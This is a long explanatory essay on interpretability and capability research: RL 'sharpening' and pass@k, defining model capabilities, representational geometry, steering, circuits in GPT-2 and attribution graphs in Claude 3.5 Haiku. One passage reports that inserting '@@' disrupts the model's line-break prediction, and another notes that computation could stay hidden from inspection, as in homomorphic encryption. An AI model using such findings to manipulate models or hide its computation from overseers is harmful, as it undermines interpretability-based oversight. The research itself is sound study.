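If a decoder can match RL without changing the model's weights, RL may only make the model's existing solutions more likely. Researchers call this hypothesis "sharpening". They often test it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability c, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − c)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. Raising c from 1% to 50% therefore adds 49 percentage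 points to the chance of success in one attempt, but only about 8 to the chance in 256 attempts.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RL often improved pass@1 without improving pass@k for large k, and sometimes reduced it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain how this can happen. GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ordinary RL therefore cannot learn directly from problems that the model never solves, although what it learns from easier ones might carry over.

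Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256. The model trained briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems and then went through RL. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves within 256 attempts, but it doesn't show that RL can do this alone, because the teacher's solutions supplied new information.

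Pass@k can also overstate what the original model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems given 256 attempts at each. Cai and colleagues cite conclusions more favourable to RL from studies that checked the reasoning as well as the answer, and from another that used longer training.

To find the specific choices that RL changes, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside its RL-trained version. When both models had the same top token, they sampled from the base model. When the top tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the RL model's. This raised the score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, about 90% of the way to the RL model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, alone raised its score to 13.2%. With the same opening, using the base model's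 own top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed gave 14.7%.

At those positions, RL didn't just raise the probability of the base model's top token, so it wasn't acting like a lower temperature. But sharpening the distribution over whole texts can also change which token is most likely. In the two-letter example, power sampling is more likely to start with "a", although the base model is more likely to start with "b". The failure of power sampling on AIME doesn't rule out this kind of sharpening either, since Talwar and colleagues found that the samplers don't sample accurately from their target distribution.

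RL probably didn't push this model towards its most probable complete texts, and the length of the answers is better evidence of this. The RL model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, and longer texts usually have a lower total probability. Karan and Du found that RL favoured texts with high probability under the base model, but they averaged over the tokens, which removes the penalty for length. Whether RL counts as sharpening can depend on whether we use the total or the average.

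The results fit a view between the two extremes, in which the base model can write almost every step of a good solution but often makes the wrong choice at a few important points, and RL corrects many of those choices. The improvement counts as a new ability if an ability requires reliability, but not if occasional success is enough. The experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much longer training of larger models.

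### When a model counts as having a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin define capability in a way that separates what a model can do from how it happens to perform. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when "trying" to do it. More exactly, there must be some background conditions under which the model's output reliably succeeds if the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They don't assume that the model has intentions.

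They also propose a test for "trying". A change to the input that matters for the task should change the output, and a change that doesn't matter should leave it the same. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, we can change 23 to 24, and separately rephrase the original question. A model told to answer 57 to everything would still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its original correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Evaluators would exclude such cases and count successes among the rest.

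One advantage of this definition is that it doesn't treat a refusal as an inability. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to explain it. Another advantage is that it doesn't count luck as ability. A program that picks every token at random could in principle write any proof, but it can't prove theorems in this sense because it almost never succeeds.

The test for trying is harder to apply than the addition example suggests. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that it can't distinguish between two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant changes to test. If a model rarely tries, there are few outputs from which to judge its reliability. Sampling can also change the answer when the question stays the same, so evaluators would have to compare how often each answer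 occurs rather than look at single outputs.

The phrase "some set of background conditions" matters most for Singh. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that turns tokens into logits, and count the decoding procedure as a background condition. By their definition, a model that fails with greedy decoding but succeeds reliably with another decoder therefore has the capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats temperature, tools and the computing budget as the context of an evaluation, separate from the identity of the system. But Harding and Sharadin add that sufficiently complex software around a model amounts to a new model. They consider the boundary largely a matter of convention, so their definition doesn't specify how much a decoder may do before it becomes part of what we are evaluating.

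### Dividing the credit between model and decoder

We could avoid this problem by defining every ability relative to a decoder. Qwen2.5-7B would then solve about 50% of MATH500 with ordinary sampling and 71% with power sampling, and there would be no further fact about how good it is. This is accurate, and careful researchers report their results this way. It keeps a weak form of Singh's conclusion, in which the arrangement has an ability only in combination with a decoding rule that isn't part of it. It also makes models harder to compare, because one may score higher with greedy decoding and the other with voting.

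Crediting the model with what its best decoder achieves is closer to how we talk about people. We don't say that someone can't play the piano because they played badly on a broken one. This approach also suits safety evaluations, where the worry is what a determined user could get out of a model. But no one knows which decoder is best, so every estimate is a lower limit that later work may raise. Without restrictions on the decoder, the approach also becomes trivial, because a decoder could ignore the model and look up the answers.

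If we assign the ability to the model and decoder together, neither problem arises. The pair produces the text, and we can test it directly. But we still want to know what each part contributes, especially when the same decoder works well with one model and badly with another. Singh's conclusion would also be false as stated, because the arrangement would be only one part of what has the ability.

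A defender of Singh could reply that these decoders add computation but no knowledge of the task. Power sampling contains no mathematics and uses only the model's own probabilities, which the arrangement fixes, so whatever it finds was already there. One could test this reply by keeping the decoder and replacing the model with one that gives every token the same probability. With power sampling, such a model still writes gibberish, though less of it. All the mathematics in the original results must therefore have come from the model.

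The reply is nearly right for the decoders that use only the model's probabilities, though their settings reflect a little knowledge of the task. Karan and Du chose α = 4 because it worked best on reasoning tasks. Chain-of-thought decoding and voting both require identifying which part of the text is the answer.

It fails for decoders that use a verifier, a program that checks answers. Two two-digit numbers have 179 possible sums. A program that guesses among them at random until the verifier accepts one will always get the right answer, after 179 guesses on average, but all its knowledge of addition is in the verifier. The model contributes more on harder tasks. Random text would almost never pass a proof checker, so a model that finds a proof with the checker's help must have narrowed the search enormously. Guo and colleagues mention a form of power sampling that also uses an external reward.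 This form is limited to tasks with a reliable verifier, and its successes are partly due to that verifier.

When a model uses a tool, part of the ability also belongs to the tool. If a model writes "7 × 8 =" and a calculator fills in 56, the model determines when to multiply and the calculator does the multiplication. Zhang and colleagues' combined decoder is a more extreme case, because at every step it uses a second neural network that has learned the task. Forcing the word "Alright" is harder to classify. The word contains no mathematics, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes only about 17 bits, but the researchers knew which word to pick because they had seen the RL model use it.

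Even a correct reply doesn't show that the ability was already in the arrangement. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and an exhaustive search would find it using only those rules. We still wouldn't say that the rules can play chess, because the search does nearly all the computation. A language model is much closer to a player than the rules are, and sampling at a low temperature adds almost no computation. But power sampling multiplied the number of tokens by almost nine, and other decoders could multiply it by millions. A claim about what a model can do "given a fixed decoding procedure" therefore has to fix the amount of computation as well as the decoding rule.

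## Experiments that test whether geometry drives behaviour

A pattern in a model's hidden vectors may have no effect on what the model writes. For example, the unused third entry could record the length of a text without changing any probability.

Researchers often look for patterns with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from the hidden vector. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information. To find out whether the rest of the network uses it, we have to change the vector while the model runs and check whether the output changes as predicted.

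A large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a model will change its answers, so an intervention also needs a comparison. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave models five example pairs, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. They looked for directions along which the answer's hidden vector was close to a weighted sum of the vectors of the query and the separator. They then pushed the last token's vector by the same amount along either the three directions where this sum fitted best or the three where it fitted worst.

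In three of the four models, the answer changed in 96 to 100% of trials with the best-fitting directions and in 1 to 25% with the worst. The fourth, Gemma 3 27B, showed a similar contrast on two tasks but almost none on matching products to companies (9% against 6%). The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain most of the results. But the experiment counted any change of answer, so it shows only that the models depend on those directions. An edit would show that they answer by vector addition only if it produced the specific wrong answer the addition predicts.

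### How a model counts the characters in a line

Many emails, court rulings and computer programs have lines of limited width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. It needs to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word, although its input is tokens without character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. When they wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

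Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's hidden vectors after an early layer for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (where 1 is a perfect fit). The probe measures only position along one direction, so its good fit doesn't mean that the counts lie along a straight line.

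They then intervened in two ways. First, they deleted the part of the vectors that lay in the curve's main directions, and compared this with deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting the main directions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Second, they took a case where the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, and editing only the six main directions was enough. Unlike Lee and Vijayan's disturbance, this edit had a specific predicted effect.

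These interventions show that the model uses the vector's position within the six directions, but not that it needs a curve. The evidence that it needs one comes from the attention heads, which compare vectors by inner products. If the model stored counts and line widths as plain numbers, the inner product would multiply them. The result would be 2,450 for 49 characters on a 50-character line and 2,520 for 42 characters on a 60-character line, so the head would respond more strongly to the line with 18 characters to spare than to the line with one.

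Suppose each count and each width is an arrow of length 1 whose angle grows by one degree per character. The inner product of a count and a width is the cosine of the angle between them, which depends only on how many characters remain. If the head first turns the count arrows forward by five degrees, its response peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. The peak is very broad, since the response ten characters away is still 0.985 of the maximum, but it can be sharper if the curve traced by the arrows also bends in other dimensions.

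Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose query and key maps rotate the curve of character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer doesn't do this. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the summed output of several heads with different offsets differs between the two. Late in the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to averages ranked a real line break above a real non-break about 91% of the time.

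The analysis also led to a way of fooling the model. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks a new starting point in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 without the insertion. Most of the 180 other two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and many of them also drew attention away from the line break.

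This study comes closer than the others here to locating an ability. It identifies several variables and explains how the model combines them to decide whether to break a line. The explanation draws on the weights of particular heads as well as the arrangement of the vectors. It is incomplete. For example, Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how the model works out the width when the previous lines have different lengths.

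T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several models with public weights, but didn't edit the vectors to test whether the models use the curves. Its results show that a probe's accuracy can be a poor predictor of a model's ability. Probes read the count about as well in Pythia 160M (R² of 0.744) as in Pythia 410M (0.724), but the smaller model predicted 36.1% of line breaks correctly and the larger one 63.8%. The best probe on a Gemma 3 model reached an R² of only 0.491, although models in that family predicted 64 to 75% of the breaks. The smaller Pythia model may represent the count but use it poorly, while the Gemma model may encode it in a form that a linear probe partly misses.

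### Steering along a curve

Steering means changing a hidden vector to push the model towards a different output. The usual method moves the vector in a straight line, for example from the average vector for Monday towards the average for Thursday. If the averages for the days lie on a circle, the line passes through the middle of the circle, where the model's own vectors rarely lie.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this with steering along a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden vectors from layer 28 of 32 for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's average output probabilities, and correlated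 the distances between answers along the two curves. For comparison, they also used straight-line distances between the hidden vectors.

| Task | Correlation using distance along the curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages show mainly that the hidden vectors and the outputs put the items in the same order. Distances along any two open curves correlate at close to 1 if the curves pass through the same items in the same order at fairly even intervals.

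The steering experiment replaced the hidden vector with each of 50 points along a path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more probable than any single day.

Part of this success is built into the method. The curve passes through the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, and inserting the average for Wednesday should make the model answer "Wednesday". A path of straight segments between the averages might work just as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smooth curvature. Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse test is more convincing. They searched for hidden vectors that would make the output change in the natural order, and found paths that bent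 like the original curve.

The interventions locate where the model represents the answer it is about to give. By layer 28, the model has probably done most of the arithmetic, so we learn little from steering there about how it adds four days to Monday.

### An estimate with an average and a spread

Moving a representation along a straight line can also change something researchers meant to keep fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, including its mean and standard deviation (its spread).

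Sarfati and colleagues collected hidden vectors for means from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each set formed a smooth curve. They then took last-layer vectors for a mean of 300 and moved them halfway towards the average vector for a mean of 700. The output's mean moved towards 500 as intended, but its spread became much too large. When they moved the vectors along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

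It is natural to blame the curvature, but a short calculation shows that the task doesn't require a curve. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logit of a number x can be written as

−(x − μ)² / 2σ² = −x² / 2σ² + μx / σ² − μ² / 2σ²

The last term is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. With σ fixed, the only other term that depends on μ is the middle one, which is proportional to μ. So if we leave out the final normalisation, a model with exactly normal outputs could put its final vectors on a straight line. The point halfway between the vectors for 300 and 700 would then give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, as intended.

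Llama's outputs must depart from this ideal, probably in the probabilities they give to unlikely numbers. Suppose the model adds a probability of 1 in 100,000 to every number, which would barely show in its output. At the halfway point, 300 would then be about 0.39 times as probable as 500, compared with 0.14 for an exact normal distribution, so the spread would be wider. The final normalisation probably isn't the cause. If the two end vectors are equally long, the vector halfway between them is shorter, and normalisation lengthens it, which makes the distribution narrower.

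The curve is therefore a useful guide to which vectors give natural outputs, but it may reflect small imperfections in how the model carries out the task. The experiment locates the estimated mean, but at a point where only normalisation and the readout remain. Probes could distinguish the means in every layer, with accuracy rising from 87% to 99%, but this doesn't show how the model forms its estimate.

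Sarfati and colleagues also tested a simple rule for predicting new vectors. If the mean and the spread had separate effects, we could predict the vector for any combination of the two by adding a step along each curve. The predicted vectors didn't match the real ones, although a more complicated rule might succeed. A match could have supported a geometric explanation of the ability.

### How the effective edits change across layers

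The same variable can matter at different places in the text and in different layers. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly with 144 questions of the form "Four months from January is". The models answered 95%, 85% and 70% of these questions correctly, respectively.

Haim and McNamee used two kinds of edit. One changed the input by adding the average difference between the hidden vectors for "February" and "January" at the word "January". The other changed the answer by adding, at the last token, the average difference between vectors that lead to one answer and vectors that lead to another. They measured how far each edit shifted the gap between two logits. For example, if the logit for "May" was 3 higher than the logit for "June" before an edit and 2 lower afterwards,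 the effect was 5.

Edits to the input worked best in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and edits to the answer worked best in the last third. Changing the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same pattern. The pattern also held for questions about days and clock times, with the switch from input to answer at nearly the same depth.

The extremes of this pattern follow from the transformer's design. After the last attention layer, nothing can carry information from "January" to the last token, so changing "January" has no effect. Changing the final vector at the last token changes the logits directly. The experiment was needed to find where the switch occurs and how sudden it is.

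Haim and McNamee also used 1,000 passages from Wikipedia in each of several conditions. For pairs of hidden vectors, they compared the angles and straight-line distances between the vectors with the differences between the models' next-token probabilities. When the vectors belonged to different tokens, the angles had little relation to the predictions in early layers. In late layers, vectors at smaller angles tended to give more similar predictions. Straight-line distances were a poor guide throughout. Passages with shuffled words showed no consistent relation between angles and predictions.

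Haim and McNamee used the calendar questions again to test whether angles affect the output. They changed either the vector's direction or its length, keeping the other fixed. In late layers, changing the direction at the last token altered the answer, while changing the length had almost no effect.

Normalisation explains much of this contrast. These models rescale vectors to a standard size before the readout, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) come out the same, and changing only a vector's length just before this step can't affect the answer. Haim and McNamee suggest that normalisation makes it easier for models to rely on angles, but near the top of the network it makes this almost unavoidable.

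The results for early layers are more puzzling. Ordinary edits to the input worked there, but changing only the vector's direction or only its length mostly failed. Early layers also normalise a copy of the vector before reading it, so we would expect direction to matter most there too. Until someone explains this result, it is safer to claim only that late layers use angles, and not that this distinguishes them from early layers.

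The calendar edits locate two variables, the input month and the answer, and show roughly when the model stops depending on the input month. The result on Wikipedia text is only a correlation between angles and predictions, which is expected because the readout depends on direction.

### Training a model towards a geometry

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied a representational geometry that could explain how a model applies a rule to new cases. The model saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", chose left or right, and then saw the result. Sometimes the correct choice reversed for all four words without warning. A model could then relearn each word separately, or infer from one mistake that all four choices had reversed and get the next word right.

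Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and excluded sessions in which the model hadn't learned the rules. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after the mistake that revealed a switch. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard.

The experiment tested whether the vectors form a parallelogram. Suppose the vector for "baf" is (0, 0) under the original rules and (0, 1) under the reversed rules, while the vector for "teq" moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Reversing the rules adds (0, 1) in both cases, so a readout that detects the reversal for "baf" also works for "teq". If "teq" moved from (1, 1) to (1, 0) instead, its vector would still differ between the two sets of rules, but the readout fitted to "baf" would identify the wrong set.

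In sessions with inference, a readout of the current rules, fitted to some words, was right 85.0% of the time on other words, compared with 75.4% in the remaining sessions. Readouts of the word itself were right about 99% of the time in both groups, so generally clearer vectors alone don't explain the difference. So far this is only a correlation, because working out the rules may be what makes a model's vectors more orderly.

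Zeng and Wang then trained the models to make these steps more parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word rose from 45% to 63%. The effect depended on which layers they trained:

| Layers trained | Gain in accuracy on the first new word |
|---|---|
| Lower | 4.8 points (not statistically significant) |
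| Middle | 16.6 points |
| Higher | 20.6 points |
| All | 17.8 points |

The lower layers are a useful comparison because they received the same kind of training. But to make the right steps parallel, the training procedure has to be given the rules, choice and result that go with each vector. The training may therefore have helped mainly by teaching the higher layers to track the rules, rather than by making the steps parallel. Training the lower layers doesn't rule this out if they are too early in the network to work out the current rules. A better comparison would train the higher layers to make the rules easy to read for each word separately, without making the steps parallel.

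The experiment also changed the weights, so it doesn't show how the original models solved the task. To test that, we would have to add the vector for a reversal while an original model was running and see whether the model reversed its choices for all four words. The evidence so far suggests that the ability uses the current rules as a variable and that parallel steps may help. Ordinary training on examples of the task worked even better, raising the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%. It also made the steps more parallel, although it didn't directly target this.

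### When the visible pattern hides part of the computation

So far, researchers have found a pattern and then tested whether the model uses it, but a model may also use something that the usual methods for finding patterns miss. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss their earlier experiments in which small networks learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input. One question was easy because a weighted sum of the inputs was enough to answer it, while the other required a complicated combination of inputs.

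The network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the hidden vectors and the hard one for about 5%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, therefore showed clear clusters for the easy answer and almost no sign of the hard one. The studies of counting, calendars and number lists all used this method to find or display their curves.

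A small example shows why variance is a poor measure of importance. Suppose a network's hidden vector is (±3, ±1), where the sign of the first entry gives the easy answer and the sign of the second gives the hard one. The output multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 3, so the network is equally confident about both. If all four combinations are equally common, the easy answer accounts for 90% of the variance. If we tripled the second entry and reduced its multiplier to 1, each answer would account for half the variance, but every output would stay the same.

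The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. Suppose a second network answers only the easy question, with a hidden value of ±3, and a third answers only the hard one, with ±1. The distance between the hidden vectors for two inputs depends on which answers differ:

| Answers that differ | Network that answers both | Easy question only | Hard question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 0 | 2 |
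| Easy | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 6.32 | 6 | 2 |

Laakso and Cottrell's measure, the correlation of distances, gives the network that answers both questions a score of 0.998 with the network for the easy question and −0.44 with the network for the hard one. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that it had nothing in common with the network for the hard question, even though both answer that question. Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of error in trained networks. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard questions appeared less similar to each other than to networks that answered only easy ones.

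Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn easy features first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard question first. Hard features can also take several forms. Suppose the question is whether exactly one of two switches is on. One network might have a unit for "only the first" and another for "only the second", and add them. A second network might have units for "at least one" and "both", and subtract "both" from "at least one". The first network's units have the same values when both switches are off as when both are on, while the second network's units have the same values whichever switch is on alone. Neither pair of units can therefore be fully computed from the other, although the two networks always give the same answer.

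Interventions only partly solve this problem. Researchers usually choose what to edit with the same methods that favour large, simple patterns, so they can confirm that an easy feature affects the output and still miss a hard one. A strong edit can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same answer, which makes the edited part look like the only cause.

### Computing with vectors that look random

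In principle, a system's internal states can look meaningless at every step while it computes correctly. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a method for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simple version works for addition if we keep only the last two digits of every number. To add 20 and 5 in secret, we pick two random numbers, say 37 and 85. Adding 37 to 20 gives 57, and adding 85 to 5 gives 90. Someone else can add 57 and 90 for us and get 47. We then subtract 37 and 85, which gives −75, or 25 once we add 100 to return to the range from 0 to 99. The other person sees only 57, 90 and 47, and learns nothing about 20, 5 or 25 from them as long as we pick new random numbers each time.

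Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation built from additions and multiplications. A network that worked this way could have an ability without any visible pattern in its hidden vectors corresponding to the variables it used. So the absence of such a pattern doesn't prove that a network isn't computing something.

Such a network would still have to turn its final result into ordinary logits, so the encryption example applies more to intermediate layers than to the last one, where the readout limits how well the answer can be hidden. The last hidden layer of Lampinen and colleagues' network also had to contain the hard answer in a form that a linear readout could use, even though the answer was faint.

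### Whether trained networks prefer simple formats

Trained networks probably don't encrypt their calculations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push networks towards simpler formats. Networks also tend to learn simple features before complicated ones. In a transformer, attention heads and the final readout begin with linear maps, so they can immediately use information that varies along a few directions. A scrambled format would need extra computation every time a layer read it.

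The way Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters fits this expectation. The model represents 150 counts along a curve in about six dimensions, rather than giving each count an unrelated vector. Attention heads can rotate this curve to compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such a curve is a good compromise because it takes up few dimensions while keeping different counts distinguishable. They also simulated points that attract their neighbours and repel all others in a space with few dimensions, and the points settled into similar rippled curves.

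Separately trained networks often represent the same inputs as near neighbours, which would be surprising if each network learned an unrelated code. But Lampinen and colleagues note that these similarities may come mainly from the easiest features, because those dominate the comparisons. The similarities are therefore better evidence about large, simple patterns than about the rest of what the networks compute.

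A simple format can also be hard to find. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with only probes and interventions, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They succeeded after using a method that breaks hidden vectors into many small features and doesn't require researchers to choose the quantities in advance. Once they knew which quantities the model tracked, they could use the geometry to describe the computation much more briefly.

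Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known representations can explain. In the network with hidden vector (±3, ±1), reversing the sign of the first entry would change every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one. Even researchers who had noticed only the first entry would learn from testing both questions that they still had to find the source of the answers to the hard one.

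## Whether abilities belong to the whole network or to its parts

Singh concludes that a model's abilities are "not intrinsic to specific parts". This could mean that no component is sufficient for an ability, that no component is necessary for it, or that no small set of components explains it.

In nearly every network, no component is sufficient for an ability by itself, so we learn little from finding this in a particular model. An attention head can't name a country's capital without the embeddings that supply its input and the token vectors that read out the result. Similarly, no single part of a pocket calculator can multiply 7 by 8. The exceptions are artificial, such as a large network that contains a complete smaller model and passes on its output unchanged.

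Whether a component is necessary for an ability is a separate empirical question from whether a few components explain it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. No component is necessary, because the other circuit can take over, but the two circuits explain the ability completely. Conversely, a model might fail at everything without one particular weight, even though that weight explains none of its abilities.

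### A circuit that completes a sentence

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms that training has built into a network's weights. They look for circuits, which are groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour. They claim that each component does a job people can understand, and that the ability comes from how these jobs fit together rather than from any single attention head.

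Wang and colleagues looked for such a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference across all cases was 3.56.

To find the heads responsible, they ran the model on one of these sentences but replaced what a head sent along a chosen route with what it sent for a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If the gap between the two logits shrank, the route carried information that the task needed. They started at the output and worked backwards, and found three main steps:

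1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Other heads carry this record to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues checked the third step by passing many names through the name movers' weights. The top five output tokens included the input name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then replaced the output of every head outside their 26-head circuit with an average from other sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit gap.

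The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while with an added sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the comparison with John supports their account of how the model uses repetition.

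Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of the circuit but kept them running throughout. When they switched off all of these layers except the first, the model couldn't do the task at all. They also don't explain how the heads in the second step find the second "John".

A simpler circuit that leaves out the backup name-copying heads and the heads that oppose the right answer matched the full model's logit gap about as well as the 26-head circuit did. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares their logit gaps. For the worst combinations that Wang and colleagues found, the gaps differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap, so the 26-head circuit explains the intact model much better than it explains the model with heads removed.

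### An attribution graph for a two-step question

Heads and neurons can be awkward units for an explanation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for a model's feed-forward layers, made up of "features". Each feature reads one direction in the running vector at one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. Training keeps the number of active features small, and many features correspond to recognisable concepts. For a single prompt, an attribution graph shows how strongly the features affected one another and the output.

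*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the paper's graph of how features influence one another, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these features lead to "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

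Since the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This replacement is strong evidence for the intermediate step because it produced the specific answer the graph predicted.

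The graph doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later added explanations of these patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). The graph also contains "error nodes" for everything the features fail to reproduce. Without these corrections, the substitute for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original for only about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

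Even after researchers remove the least important nodes, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The simple explanation of the Dallas example depends on researchers grouping similar features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. According to Neuronpedia, researchers at several other organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method.

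A graph explains the answer to only one of the many questions an ability covers. But some features do the same job in very different contexts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum as near 92 and another computes its last digit, 5. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. Replacing it with a feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

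Other parts of the explanation change from prompt to prompt, even when the prompts ask the same question in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

### Single weights and neurons that models can't do without

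The most dramatic evidence that a component can be necessary comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero and compared the effect with removing 7,000 other unusually large weights:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
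| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Without the super weight, the model produced gibberish.

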